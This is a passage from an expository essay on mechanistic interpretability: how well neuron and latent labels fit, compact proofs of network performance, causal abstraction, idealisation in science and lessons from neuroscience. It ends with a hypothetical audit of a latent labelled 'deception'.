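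Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the same task but reached a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. In their account, the neurons track where single cards go. For example, one neuron tracks whether the combined shuffle moves the fifth card to first place by adding two values that depend on an intermediate position.

| Place | Value if the first shuffle moves the fifth card here | Value if the second shuffle moves the card here to first place |
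|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

If the first shuffle moves the fifth card to second place and the second shuffle moves the card in second place to the front, the values are −2 and 2. The two values cancel exactly when the places match. Otherwise their total is positive or negative, and the network replaces negative totals with zero. The neuron therefore fires only when the fifth card does not end up first, and it stays at zero in half of those cases.

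The label "the fifth card does not end up first" predicts the neuron's firing with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. The neuron fires only when the label is true, and it misses half of those cases. A second neuron with the signs reversed fires in the other half, so the pair gives a complete answer. The misses occur because the network splits the cases between the two neurons, and they do no harm as long as the circuit includes both.

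Both teams had evidence from the weights and from interventions. Stander and colleagues wrote that even in such a simple setting it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident about one's conclusions.

### Turning an interpretation into a guarantee

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test, in which they use an interpretation to write a program that proves the network is right on at least a certain share of inputs. The simplest such program runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but takes the most computation. Someone who knows how the network works should be able to skip most of the runs.

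An interpretation is better if it leads to a higher guarantee for the same work, or the same guarantee for less work. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that this standard measures simplicity as well as accuracy. An account that rules nothing out would get a perfect score in causal scrubbing, but it saves no work.

If the interpretation is wrong, the guarantee will be low but still valid, because the program assumes the worst case for anything it hasn't checked. In effect, it ablates the unexplained parts by setting them to the values that would do the most damage.

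Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, which gives about 16.8 million possible inputs. Each network has one attention head and no MLP. The head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to. The table shows four of the 102 kinds of proof the researchers tried, with averages over the 151 networks.

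| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 0.999 | 2⁴⁷ (about 141 trillion) |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 0.953 | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) |
| Also use how attention depends on the size of numbers | 0.702 | 2²¹ (about 2 million) |
| The same, without one use of the interpretation | 0.349 | 2²¹ |

The networks' accuracy is the same in every row, and only the share that each proof guarantees changes. The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third is shorter still, but its guarantee is lower because it treats the head's behaviour as simpler than it is.

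The last two rows show how much understanding improves the guarantee when the amount of work is the same. Suppose one part of a network adds 0 to the right answer's lead when some input is low and 10 when it is high, while another part does the reverse, so the lead is always 10. A program that takes the worst case for each part separately calculates a lead of 0, because it combines a low input in one part with a high input in the other. An interpretation of which inputs matter to which part lets the program avoid some of these impossible combinations, which doubled the guarantee in the networks.

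The head's attention scores depend almost entirely on the size of the number it attends to, but more so in some of the 151 networks than in others. Proofs that treat this dependence as exact tended to give higher guarantees for networks where it was closer to exact. The trend was clearest for one kind of proof, where how close the dependence was to exact accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in the guarantee.

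### Joining the rival accounts

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied compact proofs to the disagreement about shuffles. They found that both descriptions are true of single neurons, but neither is precise enough about how the neurons combine. Chughtai and colleagues, for example, had left open how the neurons carry out the multiplication.

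In the joint account, the matrices move a small set of points onto one another. The most common set for five cards has five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and the circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of points, or 25 in all. This also explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues, whose networks learned one set of four-by-four matrices much less often than another of the same size. The rarer matrices need at least ten points, and therefore at least 100 neurons.

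To test an account, Wu and colleagues build an idealised network that follows it exactly. For each input, they calculate the right answer's lead in the idealised network and the most the real network could reduce that lead. If the lead is 5 and the real network can reduce it by at most 3, the real network must be right. If it could reduce the lead by 6, it might be wrong, so the input doesn't count towards the guarantee.

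They trained 100 networks on the shuffles. The account by Stander and colleagues gave a guarantee of 0 per cent accuracy for every network. The joint account gave a guarantee of 50.4 per cent on average, which took 0.75 seconds to compute, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. The joint account's guarantee was at least 95 per cent for 45 networks and 0 for about half.

When Wu and colleagues examined the failures, they found that many networks differ from the joint account in specific ways, such as lacking neurons for some of the pairs. The 55 networks without these differences had an average guarantee of 91.7 per cent. This figure is not an independent test, because the researchers looked for the differences after seeing which proofs had failed. All 100 networks fit both earlier descriptions of single neurons. Names can therefore fit the neurons in every network even when the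 best available account of the circuit works for only about half of them.

Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions that Stander and colleagues had used to support their account, but on a network for which that account cannot be right. The results again appeared to support it, so passing those interventions is weak evidence for the account. A guarantee of 0 per cent is not strong evidence against the account either, since the proof may have assumed worse behaviour than necessary.

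### Why small deviations add up

Suppose an interpretation leaves 100 small effects unexplained, and each can change the right answer's lead by up to 0.05 in either direction. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is usually about 0.5 or less, so a lead of 3 is safe. In the worst case, they all reduce the lead, by a total of 5, and a program can't guarantee the answer without ruling this case out.

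Depth makes this worse. If each layer might double the error it receives and adds 0.01 of its own, the limit on the error after ten layers is

$$0.01 \times (2^{10} - 1) \approx 10.2$$

although the ten contributions add up to only 0.1.

Gross and colleagues found this problem within a single attention head. A simple approximation of the head's attention scores had a small error. But when they approximated each of the matrices that produce the scores and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They could fix this by multiplying the full matrices, but the proof was meant to avoid that computation.

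Gross and colleagues suspect that the way approximation errors cancel often has no short explanation. If so, a proof that guarantees only low performance may reflect the lack of such an explanation rather than a mistake about what the parts do. Nanda and colleagues found that their network improved when they deleted the unexplained activity, but a proof about the original network has to account for that activity. Gross and colleagues suggest using estimates of typical errors instead of worst cases, which would make the figures more realistic but no longer certain.

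### From small networks towards language models

Someone has to design each of these proofs by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to derive a proof from a learned dictionary instead. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it uses one shared set of latents to reconstruct activations at many layers. The main experiments apply a crosscoder with 1,536 latents to a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories.

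The proof treats each neuron as if only the latent that pushes it hardest determined its value. The pushes from all other latents go into an error term, which the paper uses to measure how strongly latents interact. In a standard crosscoder, the strongest latent supplies on average only 30 per cent of the total push on a neuron, so someone who knows that latent's label still knows little about what sets the neuron's value.

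Training with a penalty on the other pushes raised the share to 80 per cent but made the rebuilt activations about 20 per cent less accurate. The researchers also tested keeping only each neuron's strongest latent in one layer. With a milder penalty, this retained 63 per cent of the performance that the crosscoder's full reconstruction recovers, compared with 10 per cent for the standard crosscoder. Automatic labels predicted the penalised latents about as well as the standard ones, so labels can be equally good for two dictionaries whose latents combine very differently.

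The measure probably overstates interaction in some cases. If one latent adds 3 to a neuron and another adds 2, the neuron's value is 5, and each latent contributes as much as it would alone. The measure still counts the added 2 as an interaction. The latents would really interact if the second subtracted 4, because the neuron would then stay at zero and the first latent's contribution would disappear. However, the researchers compared their measure with a standard one that calculates joint effects more directly, and the two gave similar results when used to choose which latents to remove.

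The method gives a meaningful limit on the error for a single MLP layer. For the whole model, the errors are too large to guarantee anything, even at this size, and according to the paper, the procedure can't yet be applied to frontier models.

The other results in this section come from networks that learned one task with a complete list of inputs and an exact rule for the right answer. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network, so they are not unique to small transformers. However, that network also learned only modular addition. Ordinary language has no complete list of inputs, and no formula defines a correct continuation for most prompts. Nanda and colleagues add that their analysis took a lot of manual work, and that larger models use many more circuits for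 much harder tasks.

The percentages therefore don't apply to language models. A 95 per cent fit in a modular-addition network doesn't show that the addition circuit described in Claude 3.5 Haiku fits equally well. The same kinds of error are more likely to occur in both, because they don't depend on the task being small. In a large model, too, the wrong algorithm could account for most of the variance, and correct descriptions of single neurons could leave out how the neurons combine. These errors would be much harder to notice in a large model, because researchers can't run every input or calculate a useful bound.

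## When an imperfect match defeats the claim

Almost no unit that researchers have carefully tested matches its label exactly. If every exception refuted a label, almost all labels would be wrong, and so would the circuit descriptions that rely on them. But scientists in other fields routinely use descriptions they know to be false, so an exception isn't enough to defeat a claim without an argument for why it matters.

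### The case for tolerance

The usual example is the ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, which relates the pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ of an amount $n$ of gas ($R$ is a constant). Physicists derive it by assuming that the particles of a gas don't interact, which is false for every real gas. A more accurate equation adds corrections for the interactions:

$$\frac{PV}{nRT} = 1 + B\,\frac{n}{V} + C\left(\frac{n}{V}\right)^2 + \dots$$

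Here $B$ and $C$ depend on the gas and its temperature. Suppose the first correction is 0.2 per cent at ordinary pressure. It grows in proportion to the density, so it reaches 20 per cent when the gas is a hundred times denser. In the thin gas, the false assumption causes almost no error and shows that the interactions are unimportant there. In the dense gas, it gives wrong answers, and physicists use a different law.

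Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, contrasts this success with a model of nitrogen pollution that RIVM, the Dutch health institute, built in 2021. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This overstated the farms' share of the pollution and understated the highways' share, and the assumption was later dropped. Both descriptions are false, but the gas law distorts only things that make no difference to what it explains, while the nitrogen model distorted what people wanted to know. Sullivan takes this test from the philosopher Michael Strevens, who holds that a good idealisation does not distort the factors that make a difference.

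As Sullivan recounts, Fleisher (2022) used the same idea to defend methods such as LIME, which explains one decision of a complicated classifier by fitting a simple weighted sum to the classifier's behaviour on similar inputs. Critics object that the classifier computes nothing like this sum, so the explanation must be wrong. Fleisher replies that idealised models in science are wrong in the same way. They simplify, show which factors make a difference, and pick out one causal pattern among many. A description that does this can give real understanding even though it misdescribes the system.

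Unit labels can have the same virtues. "Curve detector" leaves out the neuron's weak response to straight edges, but that omission probably matters little to anyone who wants to know how InceptionV1 finds circles. Most labels, however, don't come with known limits. A physicist can say at what pressures the gas law fails, whereas the label "days of the week" doesn't indicate that the neuron doesn't activate on "Thursday" at the start of a sentence. An idealisation is also a deliberate simplification, whereas GPT-4 produced this label from a few strong activations, and the omission of "Google" and "Facebook" wasn't meant to make the role of weekdays clearer. The case for tolerance therefore covers only labels whose exceptions somebody has found and judged to be irrelevant.

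### Sullivan's conditions applied to one latent

Sullivan says an idealisation succeeds only if five things fit together: the purpose of the explanation, the type of idealisation, the ideals behind it, the rules that turn those ideals into tests, and how users see the result. She developed these conditions for methods like LIME, but they also apply fairly well to units.

Take the "starts with S" latent in Gemma-2-2B, which stays silent on "short", and suppose that the purpose is to explain how the model knows a word's first letter. Sullivan's first candidate rule, which she calls *map*, requires the explanation $e$ to give the same result as the system $b$ on every input:

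$$e(x) = b(x) \quad \text{for all } x$$

The label fails this rule at "short", and nearly any label would fail it somewhere. A looser rule, *prob*, requires only that another rule holds with a probability above some threshold. For a rare concept, even a strict threshold rules out very little. Suppose 8 per cent of tokens start with S, and the latent misses a fifth of these and never fires on anything else. The label and the latent then agree on 98.4 per cent of tokens, but the label "never fires" would also agree with the latent on 93.6 per cent.

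The third rule, *elimination*, is more useful. If $I_e$ is the set of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant, then removing any of them from the full set of input features $X$ should leave the decision unchanged:

$$b(X - Y) = b(X) \quad \text{for all } Y \subset I_e$$

Inside a network, the equivalent test is to disable whatever an account leaves out and check that the model's answer stays the same. An account that relies only on the "starts with S" latent fails this test for the word "short", because it leaves out the latent that mattered most for that word in Chanin and colleagues' ablations. It may still succeed for other words. Sullivan points out that elimination can hold for some decisions and fail for others, which gives an explanation more chances to succeed but requires researchers to test each case.

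Sullivan knew of no experiment that captures elimination for LIME and similar methods. Researchers who study circuits have something close to one in causal scrubbing, which scrambles everything that an account treats as irrelevant.

Whether an imperfect match defeats a claim depends on the claim's purpose. Sullivan gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who is told to pay down their debt. This can be good advice even if gender weighed most heavily in the refusal, but it becomes deceptive when the bank presents debt as the reason. The same may be true of a latent that works well for steering. It can be accurate and useful to say that raising the latent makes the model write about hair, but it takes separate evidence to show that this latent normally determines whether the model writes about hair.

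One of Sullivan's remedies for a failed idealisation is to use several imperfect models together. Chemists do this with two theories of chemical bonds that make incompatible assumptions. The closest equivalent for units is to give each latent one label for the inputs that activate it and another for the outputs it promotes, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did. Sullivan warns that combining models also requires a rule for weighing them when they conflict, and nobody has proposed one for labels.

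### When a misfire is the network's mistake

When burnt toast sets off a smoke alarm, we call it a false alarm and don't conclude that "smoke alarm" is the wrong name for the device. The weekday neuron's response to "Google" may likewise be an error, in which case it is no evidence against the neuron's label.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property in some task. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to do the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property.

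Their example is a task for children and animals. A child sees two shapes and two faces, and should answer yes if both pairs match or both differ. A natural algorithm has one variable for "the shapes match" and another for "the faces match", and answers yes when the two variables agree. Suppose a network follows this algorithm almost perfectly, but one pair of different faces puts it in the state it normally has for matching faces, so it gives the wrong answer. It seems natural to say that the network misrepresented the two faces as matching, and that this explains its mistake.

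However, the variable may instead stand for "the faces match, or they are this particular pair". This description fits the network perfectly, and under it the network correctly computes a slightly odd function and misrepresents nothing. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the misfire counts as misrepresentation only if we have a reason to prefer the simpler, less accurate description. We face the same choice with the weekday neuron, which we could describe as "weekday", with errors, or as "weekday, or a company name after *on*", with fewer errors.

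Correlation, precision and recall can't settle whether an imperfect match between a unit and a concept defeats a claim about a circuit. In *Use and usability*, a review of how different fields use the word "representation", Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe a person who puts on glasses that flip the image and reaches left for something on the right. The person's visual system carries as much information about the object's position as before, so measuring that information alone wouldn't reveal the error.

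Geiger and colleagues suggest some reasons for preferring the simpler description, without committing themselves to any. One is that if a larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it, the simple algorithm is an ideal towards which the network moves. The modular-addition network fits this idea well, since Nanda and colleagues lowered its loss by deleting activity that the formula leaves out. But a finished network no longer learns, so this reason applies mainly during training. For latents, it can even favour the exception over the simpler description. The sparsity penalty favours keeping the "starts with S" latent off at "short", so training moves the latent towards silence there, and by this standard the silence isn't an error.

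Another reason is simplicity. By itself this proves too much, because "never fires" is simpler than any real label. Simplicity has to be weighed against accuracy, and Geiger and colleagues mention a principle that does this, minimum description length. It favours the description for which the words plus the list of corrections are shortest. If a unit fires on a share $p$ of some group of inputs, recording which ones takes about

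$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per input. Recall the invented weekday unit, which fires on 80 of 100 inputs with a weekday and 120 of 900 without. Suppose that 60 of those 120 firings are on company names after "on", and that the unit fires on every such name.

| Label | Bits needed to record the firings |
|---|---|
| None | 722 |
| "Weekday" | 582 |
| "Weekday, or a company name after *on*" | 384 |

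The extra clause saves 198 bits and its six words take 90 bits to state, at 15 bits a word, so the longer label is better. A clause for a single stray firing would save only about 3 bits, while singling out one input among 900 takes about 10. Simplicity therefore supports treating isolated misfires as errors, but changing the label when the misfires share a pattern. Huang and colleagues found a coherent pattern in most of the false alarms they examined, so simplicity will not justify keeping many of GPT-4's labels. The result also depends on the language of the labels, because a category without a short name in English looks complicated even if the network represents it very simply.

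Their third reason is that simpler descriptions may predict better. If the child compares the two pairs by the simple algorithm, she should also succeed when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces. If she fails, Geiger and colleagues would say that the variable stood at best for sameness within a limited domain, and never for sameness in general. They cite experiments in which researchers found such variables inside language models and could then predict how the models would handle new versions of a task, such as a question about prices with the currency changed from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

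Prediction is the best of these reasons because a label can fail the test, and some have. Munigety's name latents kept firing when he reworded the prompts, but the average effect of ablating one fell by about half. Many "reasoning" latents fired on texts that contained the right phrases but no reasoning. Calling those firings errors would dismiss evidence against the label.

### How causal abstraction handles near misses

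The theory of causal abstraction gives an exact meaning to "the network implements this algorithm". Let $L$ be the network and $H$ the algorithm. A map $\tau$ translates the network's states into states of the algorithm, and a map $\omega$ does the same for interventions. The match is exact if, for every permitted intervention $i$ on the network,

$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

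In an exact causal abstraction, intervening on the network and translating the result always gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. A single exception violates this condition, so *Causal Abstraction* also defines approximate versions for real networks, measured by interchange intervention accuracy.

Suppose the task with faces uses ten expressions, which gives 100 ordered pairs, and the network gets one pair wrong. If researchers swap in the "faces match" value from inputs chosen at random, the simple description's prediction fails whenever the chosen input contains that pair, so its accuracy is 99 per cent. The rival description with the built-in exception scores 100 per cent. The simple description can never score higher than a rival that lists all the exceptions. The score shows how far a description is from the network, and people have to decide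 whether that is close enough.

An average also hides how the failures are distributed. Here the algorithm is always wrong about one pair and always right about the rest, so 99 per cent is a poor guide for someone who cares about that pair. Proofs about small networks avoid this problem because they count only inputs proven to succeed. When Senthil Kumar swapped the S-inhibition signal in GPT-2 small, the prediction held for 64.5 per cent of pairs. It would help to know whether the failures were random or had something in common.

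The choice of the translation $\tau$ matters even more than the threshold. Networks usually spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers have to re-describe a layer's activations to find it. In a network trained on the task with shapes and faces, no set of neurons played the role of either variable. The researchers found both after rotating the activations, a translation that Geiger and colleagues consider modest.

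Even when a researcher only rotates the neurons, a test can support an algorithm that the network does not use. In an invented example, a network copies three numbers into three neurons and adds them all in its last step. A researcher suspects that it first adds the first two numbers, so she uses a rotation to describe the first two neurons by their sum and their difference (second minus first). On the input (7, 2, 6), the sum is 9. She then runs the network on (1, 2, 3), changes the sum from 3 to 9 and leaves the difference at 1. The first two neurons become 4 and 5, and the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as she predicted. The test would have worked equally well for the hypothesis that the network first adds the last two numbers. The network therefore passes as an implementation of both algorithms, although it never adds two of the numbers before the third.

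In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the translation can be any function. In Geiger and colleagues' summary, the assumptions are roughly that the network gives the right outputs, it is large enough for the algorithm to fit, and its layers lose almost no information.

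The last assumption helps explain why this is possible. If a layer preserves everything about the input, a sufficiently complicated translation can recover the input and calculate whatever the algorithm would have calculated by that point. The researcher then attributes the result to the network, although the translation computed it.

Most researchers avoid this problem by allowing only linear translations, on the hypothesis that networks encode features linearly. Sutter and colleagues point out that the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction. Researchers who drop it have no principled way to trade the complexity of a translation against its accuracy, but if they keep it, their conclusion depends on an assumption about how models store information, and the method can't confirm that assumption.

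Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a milder conclusion. Every network may implement every algorithm in a minimal sense, because some set of interventions would control it in that way. Those interventions are so contrived that, by their account, Sutter and colleagues couldn't find them in practice even with powerful learned translations. Most such implementations explain nothing, because they don't help anyone predict what the network will do on new inputs. An algorithm is more likely to generalise if it uses parts native to how the network works, and a linear translation is a reasonable guess at what is native, since later layers can easily use linearly encoded information. It is only a guess, because small recurrent networks sometimes store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, although Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable with a non-linear code in a large pretrained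 language model.

The more freedom researchers had in finding a match, the closer it should be and the more thoroughly it should be tested on inputs not used in the search. Even a rough match is informative when someone names a single neuron, because they don't translate the activations. Someone who searches a dictionary of a million latents, or trains a rotation to make the interchange test succeed, has far more opportunities to find a match by luck.

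### Doubts about concepts in units

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, accepts that networks learn some human concepts but argues that there is no good evidence that single units represent them. He says that a part of a network represents a concept if it is active when the concept is present and if removing or changing the part removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. He argues that the best-known "detectors" meet both conditions poorly.

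For the first condition, he cites *Network Dissection*, which called a unit a detector when its intersection over union with a concept exceeded 0.04. Even the best examples reached only about 0.30. In ResNet, only about a quarter of the concepts in the dataset matched any unit, while "airplane" matched up to 37 units. For the second condition, he cites a follow-up study in which removing units lowered accuracy on the relevant class by about 8 per cent on average, and by 50 per cent in one extreme case.

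Redundancy only partly answers Freiesleben's argument. If 37 units respond to airplanes, removing one should have little effect, just as swapping one "years" neuron did. But if the units are redundant, the concept belongs to the group, so the group should get the name. Freiesleben also expects that removing all 37 would have little effect, but he infers this and doesn't report a test.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a representation's vehicle, the internal part that carries it, from its content, what it stands for. "Feature" can mean either, so a claim to have found a feature can be about either. One latent's failure to activate on "short" shows that it is a bad choice of vehicle for "starts with S". It isn't evidence against the content, since the model plainly has the information and uses it. Many of Freiesleben's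 objections are also objections to vehicles.

Something can also meet one of Freiesleben's two conditions without meeting the other. In the networks that combine shuffles, the product of the two shuffles explains little of the neurons' activity, so applying the first condition strictly would rule out the only part that the network uses. Freiesleben notes that models usually represent things only approximately, so his conditions need some tolerance too, but he doesn't say how much.

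According to Freiesleben's summary, Florian Boge instead thinks that networks develop "functional concept proxies", which take over the role of a concept in certain contexts without capturing its meaning or its relations to other concepts. The latents that respond to "wait" and "I need to" look like such proxies for reasoning.

A proxy may be enough for a circuit, as the "Texas" group was in Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about Dallas. The line between a concept and a proxy may also not be sharp. Freiesleben observes that learning a concept comes in degrees, as with a child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones. Still, Boge's point means in practice that a proxy's name needs to include its context, so that "indicates Texas in questions about places" isn't mistaken for "the model's concept of Texas".

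Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, object to how researchers arrive at names. They argue that the field relies too much on intuitions from individual examples, with single-neuron methods as one of their two case studies, and they call for hypotheses that evidence could clearly refute. Freiesleben cites other experiments by the same pair, in which discouraging neurons from responding selectively to single classes during training could improve performance, while enforcing selectivity made it worse. If so, a neuron that responds selectively to one class may be easy to name without being important.

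Requiring labels to be falsifiable is also the best way to guard against lazy appeals to idealisation. If a researcher can dismiss any counterexample by saying that the label was only meant as a simplification, no evidence can count against the label. Sullivan has a similar worry about people who declare a new kind of idealisation to save a method. Researchers can avoid this problem by stating the permitted exceptions before testing. The researchers who studied Haiku took a step in this direction by settling their labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention.

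*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) replies that the field has improved, since causal and mechanistic studies now more often state hypotheses that are weakly to moderately falsifiable. But it concedes that a truly falsifiable claim would need a stable causal unit, predictable effects of interventions, and clear criteria for success and failure. Latents are often not stable. In one study of Llama-3-8B, fewer than a third of them recurred between two training runs.

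### What happened to the cells in the brain

Neuroscientists were naming cells long before anyone named units in neural networks. "Simple cells" in the part of the brain that first receives visual signals respond to a bright patch beside a dark one when the border between them lies at a certain angle, and textbooks call them edge detectors. Baker and colleagues point out that such a cell could equally well represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, or a small piece of texture. If representing something only means carrying information about it, the cell represents all three. Calling the cell an edge detector means choosing one of them, and recordings of when it fires can't show that the choice is right.

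*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws a warning from the history of neuroscience. Neuroscientists first offered selective cells, such as "face cells", as an explanation of how the brain represents objects. Later they found that much information is spread across populations of cells. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers could still decode task variables after excluding the cells that responded selectively to them. Neuroscientists eventually replaced the question of how the brain recognises objects with several more precise ones.

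A name too rough to serve as a conclusion can still be a good hypothesis. Later experiments with lesions and electrical stimulation confirmed that face-selective cells contribute to the perception of faces. Their name was incomplete, but it helped researchers decide where to look. Similarly, the curve detectors led researchers to the wider family and eventually to the loop that describes every orientation at once.

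### What a result licenses

Hu and colleagues propose principles for moving from one kind of conclusion to the next. The table applies them to a unit proposed as a weekday detector.

| Principle | What the researcher has to establish |
|---|---|
| 0. Measurement | How far the result depends on the threshold, the test texts and the type of ablation |
| 1. Object | Whether a single unit is the right thing to name, or a group or a direction |
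| 2. Use | Whether later computation uses the weekday information |
| 3. Role | Which operation the unit performs, with predictions that separate it from rival accounts |
| 4. Organisation | How that role depends on the roles of other parts |
| 5. Invariance | What stays the same across inputs, training runs and models |

Inferring a region's role from its use is harder than it looks. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one song region disrupts singing at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to it. The sudden loss also disturbs circuits downstream, so the disruption is greater than the region's own contribution to singing. Research on mice illustrates the step from role to organisation. A region on each side of the mouse brain prepares movements. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the expected pattern, but when they silenced both, the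 activity didn't recover in time. It took both results to show that each side can restore the other.

A high score provides little of the evidence these standards require for an automatic label. The label may still be correct, but it supports only a limited claim, such as "fires on weekdays, with these exceptions, under this test", which may be all that someone needs.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that concern the model itself, describe its real causal mechanisms and can be refuted. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract, and that an explanation's faithfulness to a model is therefore well defined. They also state a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which they consider necessary for the field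 to succeed.

Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true set of parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without supposing that one of these levels is the real one. They think researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand, so how much mismatch is acceptable depends on that purpose.

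A hypothetical audit shows how much the task can matter. A latent labelled "deception" is tested on 1,000 conversations, 10 of which are deceptive. It fires on 9 of the deceptive conversations and 90 of the honest ones.

- Someone who uses it to decide which conversations to read gets 9 of the 10 by reading about a tenth of the total. The mismatch is harmless.
- Someone who treats each firing as proof of deception is wrong 10 times out of 11.
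- Someone who relies on its silence reduces the chance of deception from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, provided that future conversations resemble the tested ones.

None of these figures shows that the network represents deception. Researchers can decide whether to keep a label based on its usefulness, but that usefulness doesn't show how the network works. The two approaches govern different decisions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Principles like those of Hu and colleagues determine which claim the evidence supports, and the task determines how many exceptions to that claim are acceptable. Hu and colleagues also ask researchers to specify the phenomenon they want to explain before choosing what to name, so applying their principles also involves a purpose.

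When the tolerable error depends on the task, the greater risk is that the task changes and nobody notices. An auditor might accept the label "deception" for a unit because the unit is good for finding conversations to read. A colleague might later take the unit's inactivity as reassurance about a model that produces quite different conversations. A public database would show both of them the same one-word label, with no record of the errors the auditor had accepted.
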